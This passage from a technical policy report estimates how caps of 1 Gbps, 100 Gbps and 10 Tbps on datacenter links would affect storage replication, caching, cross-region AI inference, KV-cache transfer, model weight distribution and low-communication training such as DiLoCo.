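| Apple's ACOS 2.0 | 2.40, then 1.50 | Three quarters |

Facebook keeps each block whole in one region, pairs it with an unrelated block in a second region, and stores the parity of the two in a third. A server needs the other regions only when the original is unavailable, and Muralidhar and colleagues found that over 99% of storage reads stayed within a region. Dropbox cuts each block in half, adds a parity fragment, requests all three fragments and uses whichever two arrive first. Apple cuts each object into four segments, adds one parity segment and places the five in five regions. A server needs four segments to read a whole object, so at least three must come from other regions. After Apple adopted this design, traffic between its storage units overwhelmed the machines that distribute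 requests, and its engineers had to route the traffic around them.

Under a cap, an Apple region could serve whole objects at no more than four thirds of the capped rate. At 100 Gbps per site, the five regions could serve about 670 Gbps in total, or 7.2 PB a day. Divided among an assumed 300 million users, that is 24 MB each a day, about the size of a few photos. A cap would constrain Dropbox less because it splits only cold files. If Dropbox served 100 Gbps in total and its cold tier supplied 10% of that, about 5 Gbps would cross between regions, which is above the lowest cap but well within the middle one.

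Erasure coding doesn't reduce the traffic needed to initially store a file. When a user uploads a photo to Apple, four of the five segments leave the region. Each is a quarter of the photo's size, so together they take as much traffic as one full remote copy.

Recovering from the loss of a region takes more traffic with Apple's method than with full copies. Suppose five regions hold 100 PB of customers' data. With two full copies, each region holds 40 PB, and replacing a lost region means moving 40 PB. With Apple's method, each region holds only 25 PB, but rebuilding each byte requires moving about four bytes between regions, so replacing a lost region means moving 100 PB, two and a half times as much.

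Disks fail much more often than regions, and operators such as Facebook and Apple keep disk repairs off the long links by applying a second erasure code inside each datacenter. Facebook once rebuilt 240 TB in three days as a drill. Its code reads ten blocks to rebuild one, so the drill would have read about 2.4 PB. Reading that much over a 1 Gbps link would take more than seven months. *Erasure Coding in Windows Azure Storage* (Huang, Simitci and colleagues, 2012) describes codes Microsoft developed that read fewer fragments per repair.

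An operator that splits files across regions could adapt to a cap by going back to full copies, which would require about 60% more disk space at Apple. Facebook's arrangement would be cheaper, since it saves the same 25% of disk as Dropbox's and generates little everyday traffic. Dropbox considered this arrangement but rejected it because its users delete files unpredictably and reclaiming the space from paired blocks was too complicated. If operators had time to adapt, a cap would therefore mainly cost them money for disks and engineering.

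The time matters because the conversion uses the links. Turning the 100 PB of segments into two full copies requires sending about 30 PB to each of the five regions, which takes four weeks at 100 Gbps and almost eight years at 1 Gbps. Apple's migration moved several exabytes over a few years. If it moved three exabytes in three years, the average was 254 Gbps, about half of what five sites could send under the middle cap.

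Cross-region coding may also become more common. Uluyol, Huang and colleagues (2020) combined it with a new way for distant sites to agree on updates, and came close to the best possible tradeoff between delay and cost in tests on Azure. A cap would hurt operators more if they adopted such methods.

### Datasets for rented accelerators

Companies that train AI models often keep their data with one provider and rent accelerators from another. Before a job starts, they stage the dataset by copying it to storage near the accelerators. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes traffic reports that distinguish hyperscalers (the largest general cloud providers) from "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing for AI). The reports cover only Backblaze's customers, and Backblaze sells a fast-transfer service for staging, so the reports show how large these flows can be but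 not how common staging is.

Backblaze's *Network Stats for Q3 2025* attributed nearly a quarter of the company's August 2025 traffic to neoclouds. *Network Stats for Q4 2025* revised that share to 19.8% and reported 18.4% for the fourth quarter, while the hyperscalers' share rose from 3.5% to 18%. The two groups' combined share then fell from 36.4% to 25.5%, according to *Network Stats for Q1 2026*. Backblaze suggests that the fall may reflect holidays, or that customers can work for months with a dataset they have already uploaded. Customers also send finished models and new data back to storage, so not all of this traffic is staging.

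For a link cap, the rates matter more than the shares. Backblaze's *Network Stats for Q2 2026* (2026) reports that at one point in the company's network in May 2026, traffic with neoclouds totaled 200 to 350 Gbps and traffic to hyperscalers ranged from 50 to 150 Gbps. In an hour of sample data, a single unnamed network drew about 72 Gbps from Backblaze and sent back about 4 Gbps. If all 72 Gbps went to one AI site, it would use almost three quarters of a 100 Gbps cap. Backblaze also says it routinely supports transfers of 100 Gbps to 1 Tbps for single customers.

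Backblaze describes the datasets as multi-petabyte. A 5 PB dataset would take 15 months to stage at 1 Gbps, 4.6 days at 100 Gbps and 67 minutes at 10 Tbps. Text datasets are far smaller. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), stored at four bytes each, takes up 60 TB and would arrive in under six days even at 1 Gbps. The lowest cap would therefore mostly hurt customers who train on video, images or scientific measurements.

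Those customers could ship the first copy on drives, keep it at the AI site and send only additions over the link. This works well if datasets do stay unchanged for months. It also ties the customer to that site, because moving to a cheaper neocloud means shipping the whole dataset again. A cap would therefore favour providers with storage and accelerators on the same site, and hurt companies like Backblaze.

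Customers could also shrink the data before sending it. *Global analytics in the face of bandwidth and regulatory constraints* (Vulimiri, Curino and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in business analytics, where companies copied all their data to a central location before querying it. Filtering data where it is stored and sending only what the job needs avoids much of the transfer. For training, this might mean discarding duplicates or reducing the resolution of video, but a developer that needs every frame would save little.

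### Cache fill and the hit ratio

If a cache near the user already holds what the user wants, the request is a hit, and the source doesn't have to send anything. The hit ratio can be a share of requests or of bytes, and for a link cap the share of bytes matters:

traffic from the source = users' demand × (1 − hit ratio)

If users draw 10 Tbps and caches supply 95% of the bytes, the source has to send 500 Gbps. If caches supply 99%, the source sends only 100 Gbps, so an increase of four percentage points cuts its traffic by four fifths. For a single source to fit under a 1 Gbps cap, caches would need to supply 99.99% of the bytes.

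This assumes that the cap doesn't count what caches send to users' homes. If it counted everything that leaves a building, it would constrain even a small cache. Netflix was already serving over 90 Gbps from a single server in 2016, nearly all of the middle cap.

Real hit ratios depend heavily on the content. At Facebook, Muralidhar and colleagues found that about 30% of requests got past the caches to storage, rising to about 55% for files over three months old. These figures imply hit ratios of about 70% and 45%, measured by requests and excluding copies on users' own devices. If the same ratios held for bytes, 10 Tbps of demand would require 3 Tbps from storage, or 5.5 Tbps for the older files. The ratios were low because a social network stores billions of photos, most of which interest only a few people. The measurements are more than a decade old, but that is probably still true.

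A film service has far fewer files and far more viewers per file. Netflix (2021) says its servers can handle "up to 100%" of an internet provider's Netflix traffic locally, which is a ceiling, not a measured average. Netflix can get close to that ceiling because it knows its catalogue in advance. Each server holds part of the catalogue and downloads new and newly popular titles every day, in off-peak hours agreed with the internet provider. Analysys Mason's *Modelling the impact of Netflix traffic and Open Connect* (2022) says the links into a provider's network then typically carry only these downloads, known as cache fill.

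When a distributor sends content ahead like this, the traffic depends on the amount of new content and the number of caches, not the number of viewers. For example, if a service added 10 TB a day and had 1,000 caches, sending every copy from one source would take 926 Gbps. Netflix avoids most of this long-distance traffic in Australia by copying each file across the ocean once and then replicating it to servers inside each internet provider's network.

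If caches relayed content to one another, the service could just keep up under the lowest cap. At 1 Gbps a site can send 10.8 TB a day, enough to pass on one copy of the day's content. The caches would therefore have to form a long chain, and a fault in one would delay all those after it. At 100 Gbps the source could supply 108 caches directly, and those could easily supply the rest. The service could also send less, for instance by giving small caches only the most popular films, but this would lower the hit ratio.

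### Live and personal content

A live broadcast such as a football match cannot be sent to caches ahead of time, but the source only has to send each cache one stream, which the cache copies for every viewer nearby. If a channel takes 50 Mbps in all its quality levels (an assumed figure), feeding 1,000 caches directly takes 50 Gbps, however many people watch. Under a 1 Gbps cap, the source could feed 20 caches, and each of these could feed 20 more, which would add a slight delay. The cap would therefore allow a single big broadcast but not a television service with 200 channels, because each cache would need to receive 10 Gbps. Services where anyone can broadcast would be even harder to support, since many streams have only a handful of viewers and sharing them saves little bandwidth.

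Caching helps least with content made for one person, since nobody else will request it. Baron and colleagues report that iCloud, which holds people's photos, mail and device backups, accounts for 52% of the data read from Apple's storage, while Apple Music, Apple TV and similar services account for only 11%. Caches handle most of the demand for those services' songs and films.

Personalised web pages are small enough that links under even a tight cap might carry many of them. A million people using 10 kbps each need 10 Gbps, which is too much for one site at the lowest cap but not for a dozen sites. Video calls and games streamed from a datacenter need far more bandwidth, and they have to arrive immediately. The operator can place the servers closer to users so most of the traffic never passes between datacenters, but those servers then need up-to-date copies of users' data.

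### What fails at each cap

The table is based on the examples above and gives each use the whole allowance. In practice, these uses would share it with one another and with disaster-recovery replication.

| Use | 1 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 10 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote cold tier of 100 PB | Retrieval falls behind | Fits | Fits |
| Whole-file reads in one region with Apple's design | 1.3 Gbps | 133 Gbps | 13 Tbps |
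| Staging a 5 PB dataset | 15 months | 4.6 days | 67 minutes |
| Caches one source can feed directly with 10 TB a day | 1 | 108 | 10,800 |
| Hit ratio needed for 10 Tbps of demand on one source | 99.99% | 99% | None |
| Live channels one cache can receive | 20 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

At a cap of 1 Gbps, splitting a large service's files across regions and staging a large dataset over the network both become unworkable. Distributors could still deliver stored video if they sent it ahead of time and relayed it carefully. At 100 Gbps, film services should mostly work. A photo service that needs 3 Tbps from storage would have to spread that load over at least 30 sites, and customers who stage large datasets would wait days instead of hours. At 10 Tbps, each of these uses would work on its own, but ten simultaneous transfers at the top speed Backblaze advertises would fill a site's allowance.

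If the cap covers only AI sites, tiering and content distribution can continue almost unchanged, because archives and video caches don't need accelerators and can run on a separate network. The cap would still slow staging, because the data has to enter an AI site wherever it comes from. At 100 Gbps, a 5 PB dataset would take 4.6 days to arrive. The regulator could shorten this by setting a looser limit on incoming data than on outgoing data.

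## The case that AI sites can serve users over capped links

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements mostly want to cap the links of accelerators and leave ordinary datacenters alone. They argue that this would do little harm, because capped chips could still do inference, and prompts and answers take up very little bandwidth. If they are right, an operator under a cap could keep serving users and send their requests to another region when a site fails or fills up. Scher and Thiergart made this argument for pods. It is easier to make for whole sites, because the pods in a site can share one allowance and copy models among themselves at full speed. At 100 Gbps per site, the argument is strong for text. At 1 Gbps, a large site could send and receive only a small part of its text. Images, video and some newer ways of running models need far more bandwidth than text.

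### How providers sell cross-region inference

Cloud providers already sell rerouting between regions as a standard product. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting out AI models, customers send requests to an "inference profile" that lists the regions that may run the model. A geographic profile keeps requests within an area such as the US or EU, while a global profile lets Bedrock choose among its commercial regions worldwide. AWS charges nothing extra for the routing and prices the global option about 10% lower, so it presumably benefits from being able to choose the region. The customer's stored data stays in the source region, but AWS notes that prompts and outputs may leave it, encrypted, over Amazon's network. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) promotes the service as a way to handle unplanned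 bursts of traffic.

Microsoft offers a similar choice between global processing, a "data zone" covering the US or the EU, and a single region. It also runs large batch jobs at half price for customers who can wait up to about a day for results. Google Cloud has a global endpoint that sends each request to a region with available capacity. Its multi-region endpoints shift requests between regions within the US or within the EU.

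These products mainly balance load and only partly protect against outages. Microsoft warns that, even under its global option, an outage in a deployment's primary region affects all the requests first routed there. A customer with a strict recovery time objective would therefore need a second deployment elsewhere and a way to switch to it.

### What has to cross the link

Rerouting a request sends the prompt across the link and the answer back. Text takes about four bytes per token, so a 10,000-token document is only 40 KB. The distance adds up to 200 milliseconds of delay, according to *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Search companies answer from the nearest region because a web search takes only tens of milliseconds to process, but a language model often needs several seconds, so its users would hardly notice the added delay.

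When an operator starts a copy of a model at a site that doesn't have one, it also has to send the weights, the numbers that training produces. These take up terabytes for a large model. The operator may also want to move a conversation's KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far and saves recalculating them for every new word. The cache can be tens of thousands of times larger than the text.

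### The two-node experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-GPU experiment, which found a roughly 100,000-fold gap between training and text inference, ran on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud connected by 100 Gbps Ethernet. For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small Mixtral model across both machines. For inference, they used Llama 2 70B to answer text prompts, Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from captions, and Wan2.2 to make five-second video clips.

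Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. It peaked at around 700 KB per second with one request every two seconds, or about 1.4 MB per picture. Video produced less traffic because each clip took much longer to compute. Loading a model briefly exceeded the limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their setup differed from a commercial cluster in other ways besides its small scale. The links between GPUs inside each machine were about 20 times slower than in a typical training cluster. The tests also left out KV caching, the experiments that take up much of developers' computing time, and other uses of accelerators such as weather simulation.

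A more important limitation for commerce is that inference traffic depends on how many requests arrive, and the researchers sent very few. The 10 KB per second they measured for text is therefore a poor guide to what a busy rack needs. They estimated that separately for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, using a rough upper figure of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token. A rack of 72 GPUs would then exchange 1.44 MB per second, which is 144 times the measured rate and slightly more than their own limit. This is still far less than training traffic, so the basic distinction between inference and training still holds. But a regulator who took the limit straight from the experiment would slow down a fully loaded rack that was only running inference.

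### A site of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose an AI site has 100,000 accelerators in about 1,390 pods of 72, all busy with inference. Multiplying each published estimate of a pod's traffic by the number of pods gives the bandwidth needed to reroute every request the site can handle.

| Requests | Traffic per pod | Traffic for the site | Share that fits at 1 Gbps | Share that fits at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
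| Text, from Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1.44 MB/s | 16 Gbps | 6% | All |
| Text with overhead, from Lucid Computing | 6 MB/s | 67 Gbps | 1.5% | All |
| Image-heavy prompts, from Lucid Computing | 60 MB/s | 670 Gbps | 0.15% | 15% |

All three would fit easily at 10 Tbps. Lucid Computing bases its figures on its estimate that a rack can read at most 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB of raw text, which it triples to cover encryption, formatting and retries. The figure in the last row is much higher because images take 50–150 bytes for each token the model reads. Nobody has checked these AI-assisted estimates against a working site.

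The totals in the table are also upper limits for a site that takes over another site's requests, because its accelerators can only process so much. If a cap counts all the site's traffic and still lets it serve its own users at full capacity, failover needs no extra allowance, because rerouted requests take the place of local ones. The receiving site does need idle accelerators, which cost far more than the bandwidth.

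An operator could send more text through a 1 Gbps cap by compressing it. Scher and Thiergart think compression can probably get below one bit per token. At exactly one bit, the site's billion tokens per second would fill the cap, leaving no capacity for encryption or addressing. An operator would have to batch many requests to compress them this well, which would delay the answers, so 1 Gbps remains a serious restriction on a site this large.

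### What pooling requests saves

Cross-region inference also lets a provider buy fewer accelerators. Providers often own their chips or reserve them for years, since renting by the hour costs much more and the chips may not be available when needed. If each region serves only its own users, it needs enough chips for its own busiest hour, and many of those chips sit idle at night. If regions can share requests, the provider only needs enough chips for the hour when total demand across all regions is highest.

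Xia and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate the possible saving. Load in each of the five regions they studied varied over the day by a factor of 2.9 to 33, but the combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29. Buying for the combined peak would cut the cost of reserved machines by 40.5%, assuming requests can always move to wherever there is room.

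They also built a system that shares accelerators across regions. A load balancer in each region sends requests to local accelerators first. If those are full, it forwards the request to another region with room, preferring one that already holds a KV cache for the start of the text. In a test with 120 simulated clients in the US and 40 each in Europe and Asia, nine copies of a model handled as much work as 12 copies that served only their own regions, a saving of 25%. The test used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with one modest L4 GPU per copy. The comparison system also spread its copies evenly across regions although most of the clients were in the US, which may overstate the benefit of pooling. The saving for a large commercial service could easily be smaller.

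The nine-copy test lets us estimate how much bandwidth such a saving needs. Each region had a third of the accelerators, but Europe and Asia each had only a fifth of the demand. If demand filled the whole system, Europe and Asia would each use 40% of their capacity for American requests. A site of 100,000 accelerators would then take in 6.4 Gbps of text by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate, or 27 Gbps by Lucid Computing's. A 1 Gbps cap would therefore remove most of the saving, while a 100 Gbps cap would leave it intact.

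Customers who must keep their data in one area already miss part of this benefit. Google Cloud says it doesn't guarantee where its global endpoint processes a request, so a European hospital may have to choose a European endpoint. Regions in Europe are busy at roughly the same hours, so pooling them mostly helps with unexpected bursts and local failures.

### Pictures and video

Scher and Thiergart concede that their limits might rule out generating images, audio and video. They suggest restricting most pods to text and overseeing the rest more closely, or letting models accept pictures but reply only in text. They consider the loss acceptable given what is at stake, though a provider that sells image generation would probably disagree.

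A cap on the whole site is less severe than a cap on each pod, because pods that generate images can use allowance that text pods leave over. If the four GPUs in the two-node experiment shared the image work equally, each sent 175 KB per second at the peak. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would send 140 Gbps, so about 70% of them could generate images under a 100 Gbps cap. Newer chips generate images faster and would send more, but 1.4 MB is a large file for a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image. If stronger compression reduced each file to an assumed 200 KB, the same site would need only 20 Gbps.

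The bandwidth a site needs to serve video depends on how fast it generates the video. Suppose one accelerator takes five minutes to make a five-second clip that plays at 5 Mbps, both assumed figures. A site with 100,000 accelerators that only generated video would send about 8 Gbps. If each accelerator could generate video as fast as people watch it, the site would send 500 Gbps. The small video traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured partly reflects how slow their machines were, so it is a poor guide to future traffic.

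### Agents and outside tools

An AI agent works in many steps and calls tools, for example to search the web or run code. Lucid Computing would move all these tools out of the pods. The model would write a short instruction, and software outside the pod would carry it out and return the result as a new request. The brief calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It would also disrupt interactive debugging, direct access to datasets and fine-tuning inside a pod. A site cap would let these continue on machines within the site, but operators would still have good reason to run some tools outside it.

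Running AI agents' web browsers outside the site should greatly reduce traffic over a capped link, because the text of a page is usually a small part of the download. Lucid Computing estimates that a pod handles more than 1,000 requests at once, or about 1.4 million for the whole site. If a tenth of these come from agents that each load a 2 MB web page every ten seconds, browsers inside the site would need 222 Gbps to download the pages. If the browsers ran outside and sent in only 20 KB of text from each page, this would fall to 2.2 Gbps. All the inputs except Lucid Computing's are assumed.

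The estimates for text can also be too low for agents, because many applications resend the entire conversation at every step. Lucid Computing's figure accounts for this only because its design sends each request to a random pod, which has to process the whole text from the beginning. Without random routing, a pod can reuse its KV cache and process only the new text. It can then handle more requests, each of which still includes the old text, so the pod receives more data than the figure allows for.

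In a test of reasoning that branches into many related requests, Xia and colleagues found that the caches already covered about 90% of the text. A site with that much reuse could take in ten times as much text without doing more computation to read it, provided it could also write the answers fast enough. Lucid Computing's 67 Gbps would then become 670 Gbps, well above the middle cap. The operator can easily avoid this by storing the text of each conversation on a server inside the site, so that applications send only the new part. Developers would have to change their software but would lose little else.

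### Moving the KV cache between sites

The KV cache grows with the length of a conversation. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives its size for an ordinary model:

cache size = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The heads here are the parts of each layer that store results for earlier words, and the factor of two counts the two sets of numbers each head stores. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with eight such heads per layer, and each set has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the model stores about 328 KB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. The text of that conversation takes about 16 KB.

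It may therefore make more sense to send the text and let the new site rebuild the cache. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports measurements for a trillion-parameter model. Reading 128,000 tokens of text took 7.4 seconds on eight H200 GPUs and produced a cache of about 2.4 GB. Moving that cache would take 19 seconds at 1 Gbps, so rebuilding it is faster. At 100 Gbps, moving it would take 0.2 seconds if nothing else were using the link. After a sudden failure, the operator can only rebuild, because the cache is lost with the site. The receiving site then has to read every open conversation from the beginning, possibly when it is already busy, but a link cap doesn't make this worse.

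A cap would hurt a newer design more, one that splits each request between two datacenters. A model first reads the prompt and builds the cache, a stage called "prefill" that takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer token by token, a stage called "decode" that depends mainly on fast memory. Different chips suit the two stages, so many operators run them on separate machines and send the cache from the prefill machine to the decode machine.

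Today they usually do this inside a single datacenter, where a cap on the site doesn't apply. Even there the transfer can be slow. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) found that moving the cache typically took slightly longer than prefill in a week of records from one application at Alibaba. Agents make this worse, because adding a short tool result to a long conversation often means moving the whole conversation's cache.

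*Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes running prefill in another datacenter that has the right chips. In its case study, 32 H200 GPUs ran prefill for the longer prompts and 64 cheaper H20s handled the rest, over a link of about 100 Gbps. Roughly half of all requests, those with more than about 19,400 new tokens, used the link, and their traffic averaged 13 Gbps. The combined system handled 54% more requests than 96 H20s would. Much of that gain came from using more expensive chips, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%. The researchers calculated these results from measured speeds and did not run the full service.

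If the estimate is correct, a cap that blocked this design would thus reduce the output of an operator with the right mix of chips by perhaps 15%. Whether the cap blocks it depends heavily on the model. The table shows how many GPUs could do prefill for another site before their caches filled the link, based on measured rates for prompts of 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Cache traffic per 8 GPUs | Prefill GPUs at 100 Gbps | Prefill GPUs at 10 Tbps |
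|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60 Gbps | 13 | 1,300 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33 Gbps | 24 | 2,400 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.3 Gbps | 97 | 9,700 |
| Moonshot's internal model | 3.2 Gbps | 250 | 25,000 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 2.6 Gbps | 310 | 31,000 |

At 1 Gbps, even one group of eight GPUs could not send its caches at full speed. The last three models are hybrids, in which only some layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and the others keep a summary of fixed size. Hybrids make the design practical over ordinary links. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that 10,000 GPUs handling only very long prompts could send their caches over about 1.8 Tbps, which is 18 times the middle cap.

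Models with smaller caches may not solve this problem. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* argues that total traffic depends on how many conversations are running and how long they are, so smaller caches partly let operators send more of them. An operator under a 100 Gbps cap could still keep both stages at the same site, as most do now. It would give up a future saving and have to place the right chips together, but its customers would get the same service.

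### Loading and updating models

Lucid Computing estimates that the weights of a current frontier model take up about 6 TB. Sending them to a site takes 13 hours at 1 Gbps, 8 minutes at 100 Gbps and 5 seconds at 10 Tbps. Under a site cap, the operator sends them once and then copies them to any number of pods over the internal network. Under a pod cap, each pod has to fetch its own copy through a capped link whenever it switches models.

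The simplest way to prepare for failover is to store the weights at the second site. The 6 TB of weights fit on a few disks, and the operator then only has to start the model. Without a stored copy, users would wait most of a day under the lowest cap. Keeping the previous version on disk also lets the operator quickly reverse a faulty update, though a corrected version takes another 13 hours to arrive.

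Releasing a new model is slower, because one site has to supply all the others. Sending 6 TB directly to 20 sites takes 11 days at 1 Gbps and under three hours at 100 Gbps. If each site passes the file on once it has a complete copy, the number of copies doubles every 13 hours at 1 Gbps, and all 20 sites have the model in under three days. This delay would be a nuisance for a company that releases a model every few months. For a company that updates its model every day, sending 6 TB daily would take up 0.56 Gbps, more than half the lowest cap, and the file wouldn't reach every site before the next version was ready.

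Customers uploading their own models could add more traffic. If 1,000 customers each uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model every week, at 140 GB each, the site would receive 1.85 Gbps on average. But many customers adjust only a small part of an existing model and could send just that part. If it were 1% of the full size, the traffic would fall to about 19 Mbps. A 100 Gbps link could handle any of these updates unless they came extremely often.

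An operator knows in advance when it will send weight files. A regulator could therefore allow occasional fast transfers, as Scher and Thiergart would for pods, or have the files checked first on a server it trusts, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest.

### Sites that do more than AI

The calculations so far assume a site that contains almost only accelerators. Many cloud campuses also hold databases, backups and ordinary servers. Converge Digest's *Google Details How Its Data Center and Global Networks* (2026), a trade-press summary of a Google post, describes training and inference that span several buildings and even campuses, on infrastructure that also serves Search and Cloud customers. A regulator would have to either cap everything on such a campus or draw a boundary around its accelerators.

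A cap on the whole campus would bring back the losses in replication. A campus with 100,000 accelerators might also store 100 PB of data, 1% of which changes each day. Keeping one remote copy current takes 93 Gbps, and text inference adds 16–67 Gbps, so the campus needs 109–160 Gbps. A 100 Gbps cap would leave room for either use alone, but not both. The operator would probably give users' requests priority, and the remote copy would fall further behind every day.

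Drawing the boundary around the accelerators exempts backups from the cap, but traffic between the accelerators and storage in the next building then counts toward it. Chatbots would mostly still work, since the documents they look up are largely text. Companies that train or fine-tune models would have more difficulty because, although they could train within the boundary, they need to save the state of the run regularly in case of a fault. At eight bytes per parameter, the low figure Lucid Computing uses for training, the state of a model with six trillion parameters is 48 TB. Saving it every hour to storage outside the boundary would take 107 Gbps.

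The operator could put that storage inside the boundary. Backups of it to another site would then count toward the cap, so the operator would want to keep only temporary files there and everything else outside. This is easiest on a new campus built for AI. In an older region, the operator may have to rewire buildings, buy duplicate storage and move customers' data, and customers who rent both databases and accelerators would have a slower connection between the two.

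The regulator also has to decide how many accelerators make a datacenter an AI site. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A cap with the same threshold would probably cover most large cloud regions, including many that exist mainly for storage and ordinary computing. A higher threshold would exempt more of these regions but leave more accelerators with uncapped links.

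## The case that an allowance for commerce leaves room for training

A single cap on all traffic can separate commerce from joint training only if commerce needs less bandwidth than training. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, rerouting text requests alone takes about 16 Gbps, and replication can take far more. Google has trained a small model across four US regions using 2–5 Gbps. Sceptics of link caps therefore argue that a cap loose enough for business would not stop separate sites from training a model together. The argument is strong against caps on whole sites but much weaker against caps on individual pods. It also relies on experiments with models far smaller than today's largest.

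Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, judges that capping the bandwidth of AI computing sites would likely be ineffective. Ansari likewise lists distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. However, Rahman considers small undeclared sites on ordinary internet connections, not large declared ones, and a regulator can at least measure the links of a site it knows about.

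### How low-communication training saves bandwidth

In conventional training, all copies of a model exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for many steps on its own share of the data. Each site then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, use the average to update a shared version of the model, and continue training from that version. If they exchange every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data.

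In the original method, a site sends nothing for a long time and then everything at once, so it still needs a fast link or has to wait. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them one at a time while the sites keep training. This brings the peak rate much closer to the average, which is simple to calculate:

average rate = size of one update ÷ time between updates

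The size of an update is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. For a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, that is 4 trillion bits, or 500 GB. If the sites exchange an update every 1,000 seconds, each needs about 4 Gbps in each direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for a training step, so 1,000 seconds would be about 100 steps.

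The way the sites combine their updates can increase the bandwidth they need. If eight sites pass partial sums around a ring, each sends 1.75 times the size of the update, or 7 Gbps in this example. If a central server does the averaging, the site with the server needs 4 Gbps for each of the other sites, which still need 4 Gbps each.

The formula doesn't include the number of accelerators, because a site with 100,000 accelerators processes more data between exchanges than a site with 1,000 but its update is the same size. Inference traffic does grow with the number of accelerators. By the lower estimate for text, 25,000 busy accelerators produce 4 Gbps. At any larger site, a cap that allows full text service also allows the trillion-parameter exchange. At a site with 2,500 accelerators, a cap matched to text would be 0.4 Gbps, and each exchange would take almost three hours. Under Scher and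 Thiergart's 1 Mbps cap on a pod, each exchange would take 46 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small DiLoCo test shows the same difference between a tight boundary and a wide one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two machines that exchanged updates every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between them from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still reached 1.2–1.6 Gbps, which is at least 150 times the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for a node but less than 2% of a 100 Gbps site cap.

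### Google DeepMind's results

In April 2026 Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version in which the sites no longer wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects fragments of the model from whichever groups of accelerators are ready, waiting briefly for slower groups if there is time to spare. It merges the fragments, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back to all the groups. In the experiments the model had 24 fragments and the groups exchanged one at every step, so each fragment was exchanged once every 24 steps.

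Google published two bandwidth figures, based on different kinds of evidence. One comes from a real training run. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using 2–5 Gbps of wide-area bandwidth. The run used eight groups of accelerators in the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. Each exchange between the groups fitted within the computing time of a single step, so the run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same datacenter.

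Conventional training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. A link cap would prevent that, so the comparison is more relevant to a cap than to Google's ordinary choices. It suggests that a cap could make conventional training across sites impractical while barely affecting the newer method.

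The blog post also charts the bandwidth required for training across eight datacenters: 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbps for conventional training. These figures are simulated and, according to the paper, are for a 5-billion-parameter model, not the 12-billion-parameter one. The simulation assumes that a step takes one second and that the accelerators spend 95% of their time computing. With five-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 Gbps.

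The 0.84 Gbps figure, less than a two-hundredth of the conventional one, also depends on compressing each value from 16 bits to 4. Without this compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps, about a sixtieth of the conventional figure. The simple formula gives 0.83 Gbps for the compressed version (20 billion bits every 24 seconds). This is close to the simulated 0.84 Gbps partly by luck, because the simulation also accounts for the ring and for the time available for each transfer.

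Decoupled DiLoCo seems to lose little quality compared with conventional training at the sizes tested, which were 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, it averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, against 56.2. In a separate test at 2 billion parameters, 4-bit compression raised the model's error on held-out data by 0.09%, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32%. Reducing communication further would therefore require a better compression method or less frequent exchanges.

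### Training needs beside commercial traffic

The top of Google's range, 5 Gbps, is under a third of the lowest inference failover figure and about 1/22,000 of the average traffic of Effingo, Google's copying service. Some of Effingo's copying stays within a region, but even if only 1% of it crossed between regions, that would be more than 200 times what the training run used.

But a 12-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards. Lucid Computing estimates that a current frontier model has about 6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each and one exchange every 1,000 seconds, it would need 24 Gbps, which is between the lower and higher estimates for text failover. Training and commercial needs are therefore closer for frontier models than in Google's figures.

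The table takes the commercial needs from earlier sections and shows how often the same bandwidth could carry a compressed update.

| Commercial use | Bandwidth | Time per update, 1 trillion parameters | Time per update, 6 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two remote copies of 10 TB of new data a day | 1.85 Gbps | 36 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Text failover for 100,000 accelerators, lower estimate | 16 Gbps | 4.2 minutes | 25 minutes |
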